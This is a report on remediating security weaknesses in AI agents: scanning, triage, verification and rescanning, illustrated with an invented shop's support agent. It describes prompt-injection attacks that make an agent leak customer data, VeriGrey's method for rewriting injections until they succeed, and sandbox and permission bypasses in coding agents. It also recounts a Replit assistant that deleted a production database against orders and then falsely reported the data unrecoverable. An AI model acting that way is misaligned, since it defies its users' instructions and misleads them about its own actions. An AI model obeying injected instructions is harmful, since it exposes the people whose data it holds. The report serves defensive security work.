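# Continuous security remediation for AI agents: rescanning, tracking findings and confirming fixes

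## What a vulnerability in an AI agent is and what resolving it involves

Security remediation means finding weaknesses in a software system, repairing them and checking that the repairs hold. An *AI agent* is a language model connected to software that lets it read data, call tools and take actions, such as answering a company's email or editing its source code. A *vulnerability* in an agent is a weakness that somebody can use to make the agent break one of its owner's security rules, for example by disclosing a private file. Teams that run an agent have to repeat remediation for as long as the agent is in use, because the agent and the attacks on it both keep changing.

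Much of the difficulty in resolving a vulnerability is confirming that it is gone. A security scanner may stop listing it because the scanner changed, and an attack that worked last month may fail today for reasons unrelated to the fix. In both cases, the vulnerability can still be there.

### The parts of an agent

A language model by itself cannot open a file or send a message. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats it as a function that takes a context (text, and sometimes images or video) and returns an output. The *harness*, the software around the model, does everything else, including running the model's tool calls and enforcing permissions and approvals. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) divides a harness into eight components. The two that matter most here are the tool interfaces, which turn the model's output into actions, and the permission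 model, which determines which actions run automatically, which need approval and which the owner prohibits.

A *tool* is any operation that the harness offers to the model, such as a database search. Some tools are part of the harness's own code. Others come from an *MCP server*, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a shared convention for connecting the two. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit known for its ranked lists of software risks. Its *Agentic AI Security Initiative* describes MCP servers as the critical connection point between AI assistants and what lies outside them. An MCP server may run on the company's own machines or belong to a supplier who can change it without telling anyone.

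From here on, this report uses the invented example of a small online shop whose agent answers its support email. The agent has four tools, which let it look up orders, read help articles from a folder named `help-articles`, send email, and query a courier's MCP server for a parcel's location.

Suppose a customer writes to ask whether she can return a kettle that arrived broken. The harness combines her message, the shop's standing instructions (the *system prompt*) and a description of each tool into one block of text, and passes it to the model. The model returns structured text that requests the order tool and gives her order number. This request has no effect outside the system until the harness acts on it. Before running the tool, the harness may check permissions, apply policy rules, validate the order number or hold the action until a person approves it, all of which *Code as Agent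 Harness* (2026) lists as possible gates. The harness then runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The model requests the article on returns, and the harness opens the file and adds its contents to the text. On the third call, the model writes a reply and requests the email tool. The harness sends the message and logs each step.

So the model chose every action, and the harness performed them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this division, in which the harness leaves all reasoning to the model and does not check its outputs. A harness built this way will run a bad request like any other unless some check on execution stops it.

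### Code flaws and behavioural weaknesses

A *finding* is one report of a suspected vulnerability, made by a scanner or a human tester. It may be false or duplicate another finding. A tester gives the shop two findings.

**Finding A: the file tool reads outside its folder.** The tool takes a file name from the model, joins it to the path of `help-articles` and opens the file at the resulting path. The tester had the agent request `../orders/all-customers.csv`. The two dots mean "go up one folder", so the tool left the `help-articles` folder and returned the shop's full customer list on every attempt.

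**In Finding B, an email sometimes makes the agent forward private data.** The tester wrote an email that looked like an ordinary complaint but included a paragraph telling the agent to forward another customer's recent orders to an outside address. The agent did so in 12 of 100 attempts, giving an *attack success rate* (the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) of 12%. The technique is *prompt injection*, in which text in material the agent reads causes it to follow an attacker's instructions.

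Finding A is a *code flaw*, a weakness in the agent's ordinary software that behaves the same way each time. The shop can repair it with a few lines of code that work out the full path of the requested file and refuse the request if that path lies outside the folder. The flaw can then no longer be exploited through that piece of code, whatever the model asks for or however an attacker words an email. *Beyond the Patch* (2026), a study of repaired flaws in agent frameworks, points out that several code paths often lead to the same boundary, such as a read tool and a write tool, or one loader for local tools and another for templates. If the shop's harness also loads email templates by file name, the same two dots may work there, so removing the flaw requires finding every place where it occurs.

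Most published vulnerabilities in this kind of software are of A's sort. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 GitHub security advisories (public notices of vulnerabilities in software packages) for packages related to language models. The advisories carried 99 different labels from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. The largest group was injection in the older sense, where a program runs an attacker's text as a command or database query. The study found no implementation weakness peculiar to language models. This is good evidence that agents inherit the old problems, but weak evidence that they have no new ones. Advisories record flaws in released packages, so they are not well suited to describing a model's tendency to follow instructions in a stranger's email.

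Finding B is a *behavioural weakness*, a tendency of the model to do something unsafe on some fraction of attempts, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP, explained why in a talk covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*: a language model processes the system prompt, the user's request and any retrieved text as one sequence of tokens (small units of text), and no reliable mechanism gives one part authority over another. The shop can tell the model in its system prompt to ignore instructions in customers' mail, but that sentence sits in the same sequence as the attacker's paragraph. It may reduce successful attacks from 12 in 100 to two, but a differently worded attack may raise the number again.

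The shop can also limit the damage. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) examines a similar failure in an assistant that handles security alerts, and concludes that the remedy "is not a single model patch". Some of the controls it lists make the assistant harder for an adversary to influence, some restrict what an influenced assistant is authorised to do, and some detect when its behaviour has gone wrong. For the shop, these might be a filter on incoming mail, a rule that the email tool can write only to the customer who wrote in, and an alarm when a reply contains another customer's order.

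The rule about recipients is code, so it works every time and stops the forwarding in finding B. But it doesn't change the model. An attacker can write from his own address and ask for the other customer's orders in the reply, and the rule will let that reply through. To prevent this, the shop would also have to restrict the order tool so that it returns only the orders of the person writing. A team can prevent one consequence of a behavioural weakness with near certainty and still have the weakness, which is why fixes usually make it rarer or less harmful.

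As a rule of thumb, such weaknesses are dangerous when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for this combination. The support agent does all three and could hardly do its job otherwise. Meta's "Rule of Two" would let an agent have at most two of these properties in a session without human approval. Fogel called both ideas helpful for limiting damage but not complete defences.

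The two kinds can also combine. An attacker outside the shop has no direct access to the file tool, but can send an email instructing the model to request `../orders/all-customers.csv`. Finding B therefore lets an outsider exploit finding A. Repairing A stops that request from reaching the customer list but does not reduce the attacker's influence over the model.

### What the 2026 record contains

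OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* is a survey of the field for developers, security professionals and decision-makers. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, the 2025 edition catalogued plausible threats, while the 2026 edition links nearly every category of risk to catalogued vulnerabilities, vendors' advisories and breach reports. The survey tracked 53 agent projects, 28 of them coding agents. The five with the most security advisories were the workflow platform n8n (57), Claude Code (22), AutoGPT (15), Dify (13) and Roo-Code (11).

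VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* reports OWASP's observation that the number of advisories appears to follow a project's adoption and community activity, and not only how autonomous the software is. These counts therefore do not rank the projects by safety. n8n has more than four times as many advisories as Dify, possibly in part because more people have examined it. The counts come from a single snapshot in April 2026, but they show that people are finding and publishing a fair number of vulnerabilities in widely used agent software, so a team that builds on such a project should expect to install fixes.

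Prompt injection can play a part in six of the ten categories in OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) released in December. The categories include hijacking of an agent's goal, misuse of its tools, poisoning of its memory and unexpected code execution. This is a count of the kinds of failure that can involve injection, not a share of incidents. OWASP also publishes a separate list for language model applications in general, and in the August 2026 edition practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running. Recorded incidents are few, according to the title of Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, so the high ranking rests largely on expert judgement about what attackers could do.

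Some documented cases involve failures in a harness's permissions or in its *sandbox*, the enclosure that restricts what a running program can reach. In the coding agent Cursor, an attacker could bypass permissions by tampering with the environment in which the agent ran commands, so that a pre-approved command such as `git branch` ran the attacker's code. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, the agent's own output could redefine the sandbox's boundary. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* argues that these two protections fail independently, so a vendor that reports a single "security layer" has not told its customers which of them held.

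A behavioural weakness can cause harm without an attacker. In 2025 a Replit coding assistant deleted a production database after its user had told it to change nothing, then falsely reported that the data was unrecoverable. According to Help Net Security, OWASP argues that an attacker would exploit the same permissions through prompt injection, and that containing either threat takes the same work.

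### The remediation cycle

The work is a repeating cycle of five stages. It begins with *detection*, when scanners and testers produce findings. In *triage*, somebody decides whether each finding is real, how serious it is and who will deal with it. One attempt is enough to show whether finding A is real, but a colleague who checks finding B by trying the tester's email once has an 88% chance of seeing the agent behave correctly, and may dismiss the report.

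Security teams often prefer the word *mitigation* to *fix*. A mitigation is any change meant to remove a vulnerability, make it harder to exploit or limit the damage. The path check for finding A and the mail filter for finding B are both mitigations, but only the path check could remove the weakness it addresses.

*Verification* then tests whether the mitigation did what the team intended. The team needs a *closing condition*, which is the test result, written down in advance, that it must obtain before marking the finding resolved. Without one, the team may be tempted to rerun the tester's attack, see it fail and close the ticket. Such a rerun is a *replay test*, which is worth doing but shows only whether the reported attack still works. *Beyond the Patch* separates "reported trigger blocked" from "invariant holds", where an invariant is a rule that must be true whatever the input. A repair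 that rejects any file name beginning with two dots would pass the replay test for finding A but still let through `returns/../../orders/all-customers.csv`. Catching that requires a *variant test*, which tests the same security rule through a different code path or attack.

A sensible closing condition for A would therefore be that the harness refuses access to every file outside `help-articles`, by every route the team can identify, and that the agent can still open the article on returns. Opening that article is a *positive control*, a permitted action that must succeed during the test. Without it, a crashed file tool would appear secure. The condition for B has to be a maximum rate of successful attacks, measured over a stated number of attempts and a stated set of attacks.

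*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) provides evidence that testing a fix against only the original exploit is misleading. In its experiments, AI agents took turns attacking and repairing vulnerable software. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had submitted a change to the source code. In one round that the researchers reviewed, the repair failed even though a test had confirmed that it blocked the original exploit. The attacker could adapt to each repair within a continuing session, so the results don't estimate how often ordinary patches fail. They do show that blocking one exploit guarantees little against an attacker who keeps trying.

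A finding becomes a *reopened finding* when someone shows that the vulnerability is exploitable after a team has marked the finding resolved. Either the mitigation never fully worked, or something later undid it.

The fifth stage is *renewed scanning*, which looks for new weaknesses and for old ones that have returned. Scanning is repeated because an agent in daily use keeps changing after a test is over. Guides to security testing often describe a process that ends. The manual for testing generative AI in OWASP's *Whitepapers/Guides*, for example, has eight phases, from planning to remediation, which suits a single engagement with hired testers.

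### How security changes when nobody edits the code

When neither a conventional program nor the components it depends on have changed, the team responsible for it can usually assume that it still behaves the same way. That assumption is much weaker for an agent, because much of its behaviour comes from things outside the team's code.

The model is the most obvious of these. If the shop rents its model and the provider replaces it with a newer version, the 12% rate for finding B was measured on a model the shop no longer uses. The new rate may be lower or higher. Prompts can change too. A manager who adds "always do what the customer asks without delay" to the system prompt has edited no code but may have made the attacker's email more persuasive. The data can also change. Somebody may copy in a help article from a public forum that has hostile instructions buried in it, or the shop may start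 storing telephone numbers with its orders, so that the same leak discloses more.

A third-party tool or package can become malicious without changing its name. The MCP server postmark-mcp, the first malicious one that researchers caught in use, had fifteen clean versions before its developer added a single line that sent data out. In March 2026 an attacker published two backdoored versions of LiteLLM, a package that dozens of agent frameworks use to reach their language models. The backdoor was available for three hours, and Help Net Security puts the downloads in that window at nearly 47,000. Automatic updates could have compromised a company's agent without anyone there deciding to install the new version.

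Legitimate updates also arrive quickly. Seven of the projects in OWASP's survey released new versions at least daily, and the fastest, trycua/cua, averaged one every eight hours. At that pace, a test that takes a working day to run and review may describe a version that the maintainers have already replaced. Each test result for an agent therefore needs a record of the model, prompts, tools and package versions tested.

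## Choosing what to scan and how

A scanner examines only what somebody points it at, so the work starts with an inventory of the agent. The shop's might look like this:

| Item | What the shop records |
|---|---|
| Model | The provider, the exact version and any settings that affect its answers |
| Prompts | The system prompt and the description of each tool, saved as numbered versions |
| Tools | The order, file, email and courier tools, with the source file of each and the inputs it accepts |
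| MCP servers | The courier's server, its address and a dated copy of the tool descriptions it supplies |
| Permissions | The order tool can read any customer's orders; the email tool can write to any address |
| Credentials | Which keys the agent holds and what each one unlocks, but never the keys themselves |
| Dependencies | The exact version of every package, including packages that other packages bring in |
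| Deployment settings | The system account the harness runs under, its network access and which actions wait for approval |

The inventory is useful before any scan has run. Its permissions row shows that only the model's judgement stops the agent from sending one customer's orders to a stranger, which is most of what finding B reports. The deployment row is relevant to finding A because the file tool could return the customer list only if the harness's system account could read the `orders` folder.

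Some of this information comes from outside the shop's own code. An MCP server supplies its tool descriptions when the harness connects, so the shop has to connect to the courier's server and save a copy of them. Agent Scan, an open-source scanner from the security company Snyk, has an `inspect` command that prints these descriptions.

### Scanning code and configuration

*Static scanning* means searching an agent's files for dangerous patterns without running the agent. For a code flaw such as finding A, the scanner usually traces untrusted data, here the file name that the model supplies, from where it enters the program. If the data reaches a dangerous operation, here the opening of a file, without passing through a step that makes it safe, the scanner reports a finding. Because it reads all the code, it might also report the email-template loader that no tester had thought to attack,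 but it can't show what the exposed folder contains.

A static scanner can get much less information about finding B. It can flag the line where the harness puts outside text into a prompt, but a support agent has to show customers' emails to the model, so that line will be there before and after any mitigation. The line doesn't show whether the attack works 12 times in 100 or never.

*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a static scanner for agents written in Python. Its four components trace untrusted data through code, search for exposed passwords and keys, read MCP configuration files and look for excessive system privileges. The scanner runs their results through a shared set of 57 rules, merges duplicates and gives each finding a confidence score. Findings inside tool functions start at 0.90, because the model may supply a tool's input, while those in ordinary code start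 at 0.55. The scanner suppresses findings with a final score below 0.30.

These scores can hide a real flaw. Agent Audit multiplies a finding's confidence by 0.20 when it detects a step that it classifies as making data safe. One such step is Python's `isinstance()`, which can confirm that a file name is text but not that it stays inside the folder. A finding that started at 0.90 would drop to 0.18 and disappear from the report unless another adjustment raised it. If a programmer at the shop added a type check to the file tool, finding A could disappear this way while remaining fully exploitable.

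To test Agent Audit, Zhang and colleagues assembled 22 samples of agent code and configuration in which experts had marked 42 vulnerabilities. Some samples reproduced published flaws, and others copied patterns from agents in use. The scanner found 40 of the 42 vulnerabilities and raised 6 false alarms. Its *recall*, the share of real vulnerabilities that it found, was 40 ÷ 42, or 95.2%. Its *precision*, the share of its findings that were real, was 40 ÷ 46, or 87.0%.

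On the same samples, the general-purpose scanner Semgrep found 10 vulnerabilities and the Python scanner Bandit found 11, both without false alarms. The paper gives Bandit's recall as 29.7%, but Bandit's hits and misses add up to 37 vulnerabilities instead of 42. With all 42 included, its recall would be 26.2%. The ranking stays the same, but the discrepancy is a reason to treat the comparison as approximate.

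The benchmark has only 42 vulnerabilities, so the 95% confidence interval for recall would run from about 84% to 99% even if they were a random sample of those in real agents. They aren't, and because the people who built the scanner also built the benchmark, the samples may favour the kinds of flaw that the scanner's rules cover. Precision may also be lower in practice, since a working agent probably has far more harmless code per vulnerability than these samples do, and that code can set off false alarms.

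According to its paper, Agent Audit follows data only within a single function, so it would lose the trace if the shop's file tool built the path in one function and opened the file in another. The paper's examples of dangerous operations are running code, running system commands and querying a database, but not opening a file. Before relying on any static scanner, the shop could put finding A back into a spare copy of its code and see whether the scanner reports it.

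### Checking dependencies against known vulnerabilities

Most of an agent's code comes from other people. A *dependency check* reads the list of installed packages, including those that other packages brought in, and looks up each exact version in a database of published advisories. For every match, it reports the advisory and usually the first version that fixes the problem. Snyk's general-purpose scanner and several other tools do this for open-source packages.

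The check is fast and inexpensive to run, and it covers the kind of flaw described in the 295 advisories that *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* examined. It would miss finding A because the shop wrote its own file tool, so no public advisory describes the flaw. If the shop had taken the tool from a package with a published path flaw, the check would have found the flaw at once. The check would also miss finding B, because no database lists the shop's model as 12% likely to obey a particular email.

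When a dependency check finds a match, the flawed version is installed, but the agent may never run the affected part of it. A clean result means that nobody had published a matching advisory at the time of the check. The backdoored versions of LiteLLM were available for three hours, during which a dependency check could have passed them until somebody recognised the attack and an advisory reached the database.

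### Attacking the running agent

The third method is to attack the agent and watch what it does. The tester starts a copy of the agent with invented customers and an email tool that cannot reach the outside world. The tester then places the attack where a real attacker could, such as in an incoming email, and lets the agent work while the harness records every tool call. Finally, the tester checks whether the record meets a condition for a successful attack, such as the agent trying to send an order to an address other than its owner's.

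Only this method can measure finding B, and it has to be repeated. If each attempt has a 12% chance of succeeding, ten attempts will still miss the weakness 28% of the time.

For finding A, a live test that goes through the model can also mislead. If the model declines to request `../orders/all-customers.csv`, the test passes even though the file tool would have returned the list. The tester should also call the tool directly with that file name, so that the result doesn't depend on what the model does. Even then, the test covers only the names and routes the tester thought to try.

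The three methods complement each other:

| Method | Finding A | Finding B |
|---|---|---|
| Static scan | Can find it, if a rule covers file paths and the trace reaches the file operation | Can show that outside text enters the prompt, but not how often an attack works |
| Dependency check | Misses it, because the shop wrote the tool | Misses it |
| Live attack test | Can find it, most reliably by calling the tool directly | Can find it and measure its rate over repeated attempts |

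### Agentic Radar, a scanner that combines methods

Agentic Radar is an open-source scanner that combines a static scan with live tests. Its maker, SplxAI, explained the tool's purpose in *Introducing Agentic Radar* (2025), arguing that testers who can't see how an agent fits together will miss weaknesses. SplxAI also sold security testing, so it had an interest in the argument, but the shop's case supports it. A tester who doesn't know that the agent has a file tool has little reason to try file names.

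The `scan` command reads the agent's source code and draws a graph of its workflow, showing which agents exist, which tools each can call and how they connect. For the shop, the graph would show one agent connected to four tools. The graph makes some risks easy to see, such as a route from incoming email to an outgoing message.

The scanner then lists the tools and MCP servers it has identified. According to the *Agentic Radar* page on PyPI, the Python package index, the scanner also links the tools to known vulnerabilities in a table. Each entry comes with suggested repairs, according to SplxAI's launch post. The links are based on the kind of tool the agent has, so a warning beside the shop's file tool would be a good reason to inspect it but would not show that the tool contains finding A. The warning might well remain after the shop had repaired the flaw.

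The `test` command runs the agent and sends it hostile inputs. The built-in tests cover prompt injection, leaks of personal information, harmful content and fake news. A team can add its own tests in a short text file, giving each a name, an input and a description of what counts as a successful attack. For finding B, the input would be the tester's email, and the description might read "the attack succeeded if the agent sent another customer's orders to an outside address".

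A second language model reads that description and decides whether the attack worked. This makes tests easy to write, since nobody has to program a check, but the judging model can be wrong. The table of results lists the agent's output but not its tool calls. If the judging model sees only that output, an agent that forwards the orders and then writes a polite reply could pass. For finding B, a few lines of code that inspect the outgoing messages would be a better check.

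The output a team gets also depends on the framework (software kit) it used to build its agent. The `scan` command supports OpenAI Agents, CrewAI, n8n, LangGraph and AutoGen, but the `test` command supports only OpenAI Agents. If the shop used LangGraph, it would get the graph and the table but no live tests, so it could look for weaknesses like A but could not measure B.

Agentic Radar no longer appears to have active maintainers. SiliconANGLE's *Zscaler acquires Splx to enhance AI app inspection and protection* (2025) reported that the security company Zscaler bought the tool's developer, SplxAI, in November 2025. beam's *Is splx-ai/agentic-radar still actively maintained?* (2026) dated the last code change to 27 November 2025 and classed the project as "dying" in May 2026. Meshkore's *agentic-radar* (2026), a directory entry updated on 13 June, showed the same date of last activity. Work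 may have resumed since. The existing version can still draw a useful graph, but if nobody updates its table of known vulnerabilities, the table will become less complete each month, and users won't be able to tell from it what is missing.

### Searching for new attacks

Agentic Radar runs the attacks it is given, but a real attacker whose email fails will rewrite it and try again. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) automates that process with *fuzzing*, a software testing method in which a program makes many altered copies of an input and keeps those that produce new behaviour.

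In ordinary software, new behaviour usually means that the input ran a line of code that no earlier input had run. This works badly for agents, because the same few lines of harness code run whether the model reads a harmless file or a secret one. VeriGrey instead records the sequence of tools that the agent calls, with their inputs. A search then goes as follows:

1. VeriGrey takes a list of attack goals and writes a stock injection for each. It runs the agent on an ordinary task with each injection planted in the material the agent reads, and records the sequence of tool calls.
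2. It picks an injection to rewrite. An injection gets more rewrites if it led the agent to use a new tool, to move between two tools in a new order or to produce a new sequence overall.
3. A language model does the rewriting. It sees the failed injection, the tool calls that followed and the agent's ordinary task, and it has to make the attacker's request look like a necessary step in that task.
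4. VeriGrey runs the agent again. If the attack reaches its goal, VeriGrey saves it. If the attack fails but produced a new sequence, VeriGrey keeps it for further rewriting.
5. The search ends when it has used its allowance of runs.

Suppose a first email tells the shop's agent to forward somebody else's orders, and the agent ignores it. A rewritten email claims that a refund requires comparing the kettle with the previous buyer's order. The agent looks up that order but sends nothing. A pass-or-fail test would record both attacks as failed. VeriGrey would detect the extra lookup and build on the second email.

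Zhang, Kang and colleagues tested VeriGrey on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging agents. VeriGrey had up to 100 runs on each of 97 ordinary tasks to reach that task's attack goals, which averaged 8.7 per task. With GPT-4.1 as the agent's model, it reached 70.7% of the goals, compared with 37.7% for a program that ignored tool calls and rewrote its attacks without linking them to the task. With Gemini 2.5 Flash the figures were 47.4% and 36.8%, and with Qwen-3 235B they were 81.7% and 67.6%.

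These percentages measure how good the search is at finding an attack, because a goal counts as reached if the attack works once in the whole search. A found attack may succeed only rarely, so the percentages are not attack success rates in the sense used for finding B. The researchers also wrote the comparison program themselves, because the code of the closest existing tool was not public. Switching off parts of VeriGrey gives better evidence. Without the record of tool calls, its score with GPT-4.1 fell from 70.7% to 59.6%, and without the instruction to link the attack to the task, it fell to 44.0%. The record of tool calls mattered most for hard goals, where removing it halved the score from 43.3% to 21.6%.

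The team then added defences and repeated the test on about a third of the tasks:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed when nobody attacks | Goals reached by the comparison program | Goals reached by VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 41.2% | 69.7% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 86.5% | 17.4% | 65.2% |
| Marking tool results as data to be read, not obeyed | 81.0% | 36.4% | 67.6% |
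| Stopping the agent when a classifier detects an injection | 50.4% | 5.2% | 21.6% |
| Allowing only the tools the task needs | 81.7% | 12.8% | 17.4% |

A team that tested the first defence with only the weaker program would have seen successful attacks fall by more than half, but the same defence had almost no effect against VeriGrey. Restricting the tools held up best and had little effect on ordinary use. It might help the shop less, because a support agent needs its order and email tools for most of its work, and the attack in finding B uses both.

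In a trial on Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, VeriGrey reached nine of ten attack goals, while the comparison program reached six. Another trial used OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can install add-ons called *skills* from a public collection. The researchers took ten skills that scanners had already flagged and whose harmful behaviour they could observe. As published, one of the ten led OpenClaw to do something harmful. After VeriGrey rewrote them, ten did so with Kimi K2.5 as the assistant's model, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2. So if someone triaging a flagged skill sees the agent refuse to follow it, the finding may still be correct, because the skill may only have been badly written.

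Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the rates may not carry over to an agent built today. To use VeriGrey, a team has to attach a recorder to its agent's tool calls, write a check for each attack goal and pay for hundreds of runs. The team can then replay the saved attacks to test whatever mitigation it tries next.

### Scanners maintained in 2026

Snyk's Agent Scan was under active development in August 2026, and ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded a change to its code on the 26th. It searches a computer for known agents, such as Cursor and Claude Code, and examines their MCP servers and skills for hidden instructions and other threats. The shop built its own agent, so someone would have to give the scanner the path of the agent's MCP configuration file. Agent Scan could then examine the descriptions of the courier's tools, but this would not reveal a path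 flaw in the shop's file tool or show how the agent responds to a hostile email. It could also miss a supplier's change like the one in postmark-mcp if the new line of code did not change the tool descriptions.

Running Agent Scan carries its own risks, according to Snyk's documentation. To read the descriptions from an MCP server on the same machine, the scanner has to start the server, and a malicious server could do harm as soon as it starts. By default, the scanner shows each command and asks for consent. In an automatic scan nobody is there to consent, so the team has to turn the prompt off with the `--dangerously-run-mcp-servers` option. Snyk recommends a sandbox for anything the team doesn't trust. The scanner also sends skills, tool names and tool descriptions to Snyk for analysis, so if these contain confidential material, the company should decide beforehand whether that is acceptable.

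SignalSentinel is another scanner for MCP servers and skills. According to NuGet's *SignalSentinel.Scanner 2.5.1*, its recent additions include a warning about servers that use a protocol version older than that of 28 July 2026, and a check for skills that refer to a package without specifying an exact version. It also usefully discloses two security features of the protocol that it cannot yet verify. A third option, Cisco's AI Agent Security Scanner, runs inside code editors and checks MCP servers and skills, according to *Agent Scan*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake.

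| Scanner | Main target | A practical concern |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | Python code, exposed keys and MCP configuration | Follows data only within one function |
| Snyk Agent Scan | MCP servers and skills, mostly in well-known agents | Starts local servers and sends descriptions to Snyk |
| SignalSentinel | MCP servers and skills | Cannot yet verify some protocol security features |

A scanner update can make a finding disappear even when the file that caused it hasn't changed. Version 2.5.1 of SignalSentinel, for example, no longer reports single invisible characters, only runs of two or more. Single ones occur legitimately in some emoji, so this should remove false alarms. Agent Scan has changed more, according to Snyk's documentation as copied by TypingMind. Versions 0.5 and earlier label findings with issue codes, while version 0.6 uses a different format based on risk and a new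 analysis service. The recommended command ends in `@latest`, which fetches the newest version each time, so two scans a month apart may use quite different versions. The shop should choose a fixed version, record it in the inventory and update it deliberately.

The shop could reasonably start with a static scanner for its own code, a dependency check for its packages and a small set of live tests built around the email agent. Agent Scan would also check the courier's tool descriptions. A search like VeriGrey's takes more resources and makes most sense once the simpler tests have stopped finding anything.

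### What a scan report must contain

A scan report should show someone who didn't run the scan what the scanner examined and what it found. It therefore needs the date, the scanner's name, version and settings, and a copy of the agent's inventory at the time of the scan. It should also list anything the scanner skipped or suppressed, and record whether the scan finished.

Each finding needs the name of the rule that produced it, its location, its severity, an explanation and enough evidence for a colleague to reproduce it. For finding A, that evidence is the file name requested and the line that opened the file. For finding B, it is the full text of the email, the agent's tool calls and the count of 12 successes in 100 attempts. The shop needs this evidence to compare results after a fix, which it couldn't do with a report that said only "vulnerable to prompt injection: yes".

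Agentic Radar produces its report as a web page with the graph and tables. This suits a manager or a meeting, but other software would have to extract the findings from the layout and might fail when the layout changes. *Machine-readable* output puts each fact in a named field, so a program can count findings, open tickets or block a release.

The common format for this is SARIF, the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format. Its publisher, the standards body OASIS, explains that developers often use several analysis tools and have trouble combining results when each tool has its own format. Agent Audit can write SARIF. Snyk's documentation offers JSON, a general way of storing named fields, but JSON alone doesn't settle what the fields are called or what they mean. In SARIF, finding A might look like this:

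```json
{
  "ruleId": "path-outside-folder",
  "level": "error",
  "message": { "text": "The model's file name reaches open() unchecked." },
  "locations": [{
    "physicalLocation": {
      "artifactLocation": { "uri": "tools/help_articles.py" },
      "region": { "startLine": 41 }
    }
  }]
}
```

The file containing this entry gives the scanner's name and version, and a description of each rule. The code-hosting service GitHub can read these files and display the findings beside the code. GitHub uses the version number to recognise when results may have changed because of the scanner rather than the code, according to its *SARIF support for code scanning*. An entry can also include a fingerprint that helps match it with the same finding in later scans.

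SARIF suits finding B less well, because GitHub displays a finding only if it has a location in a file, and finding B has none. The shop could give the system prompt as the location and put the number of attempts and successes in the message. It should keep the recorded tool calls elsewhere, with restricted access, because they can contain private data and working attacks.

GitHub also ignores many of the fields that SARIF defines. A copy of the SARIF definition on Hugging Face includes a field for marking a check as passed, failed or needing review, but GitHub's list of supported fields omits it. GitHub accepts up to 25,000 results from a scan but includes only the 5,000 most severe, so a minor finding can drop out because more serious ones have appeared.

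A scanner that crashes at the start and one that finds nothing can both produce an empty list of results. OASIS's *Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF) Version 2.0* (2019), a draft of the standard, included a field called `executionSuccessful`, which records whether the scanner ran properly. GitHub doesn't use this field, so the shop's own software should check it before uploading the file and reject any scan that failed.

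## Deciding when to scan again

A scan report describes the agent as it was on the day of the scan. The shop has to decide which later events make the report out of date and what kind of scan each one justifies. Checking code takes seconds and a live attack test can take hours, so the shop can't sensibly run everything after every change. It might settle on this plan:

| When | What runs | Who receives the result | What a failure blocks |
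|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody proposes a change to the code or prompts | Static scan, dependency check and fixed tests of the tools | The person proposing the change | Adding the change to the shared code |
| A new version is ready | Live attack tests | The person in charge of the release | The release |
| A new model, tool or data source is available | Live attack tests and a review of the difference | The agent's owner | The switch to the new model, tool or source |
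| Every day | Dependency check and a comparison of the courier's tool descriptions | The agent's owner | Use of the affected package or tool, until someone has looked at it |
| Every three months | Full scan, including new attacks | The agent's owner and the programmers | Nothing automatically, though the owner may switch off a tool |

The dependency check appears twice because somebody may publish an advisory after a package has passed.

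### Checks on each proposed change

A check that runs on every proposed change has to be fast and give the same result each time, or programmers will learn to ignore it. Leaving the model out of the check makes both possible. For finding A, a test can call the file tool directly with `../orders/all-customers.csv` and pass only if the tool rejects the path.

*Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes such a system for an agent that takes food orders. The system's 225 tests run without a model and finish in 2.39 seconds. Each part of the harness has its own group of tests, and a fall in any group's pass rate blocks the change. When the researchers disabled a defensive filter, the overall pass rate fell by only 5 percentage points, but the rate for the filter's group fell by 63. A group with no tests is marked "uncovered" instead of 100%. The researchers chose the faults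 themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how many accidental faults the tests would catch.

Static scanners need a more selective rule, because some kinds of warning are usually wrong. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, ran a pattern-matching scanner over the code of 14,353 MCP servers and checked 42 warnings of each of seven kinds by hand. Warnings about dependencies without a fixed version were right 93% of the time, and those about command injection 17% of the time. Kraishan recommends letting the reliable kinds block a change and having software trace the data flow behind the others before a person sees them. These rates come from one scanner and one person's checks, so the shop should measure how often its own scanner's warnings are right before letting them block anything.

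### Live tests before a release

In the food-ordering system, the median live conversation took 73 seconds, about thirty times as long as the whole set of tests that run without a model. Measuring a weakness like finding B takes many conversations, so it makes more sense to run live tests before a release than on every proposed change.

A *release gate* is a check that a new version must pass before it goes into use. A gate that blocks any version with an open serious finding can do harm. Suppose a new version repairs finding A but leaves finding B at 12%. The gate would block it because of B, even though the version in use has B too, and the customer list would stay exposed through A.

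A better rule compares the new version with the one it would replace. The gate blocks the release if a known weakness has become worse by more than chance would explain, if a serious new one has appeared, or if the test did not finish. Finding B stays open in the shop's records whether or not the gate blocks the release. In an emergency, the person in charge should be able to override the gate, but only with a written reason and a date by which the missing test will run.

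There is some evidence that such gates catch problems. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) tested a gate on software that handles support tickets, using a prompt with key safety constraints removed. The share of results that complied with policy fell by 97 percentage points on one set of tickets and 93 on the other, and the gate reliably rejected the change. But a manager's added "without delay" might move finding B's rate by only a few points, which is much harder to detect.

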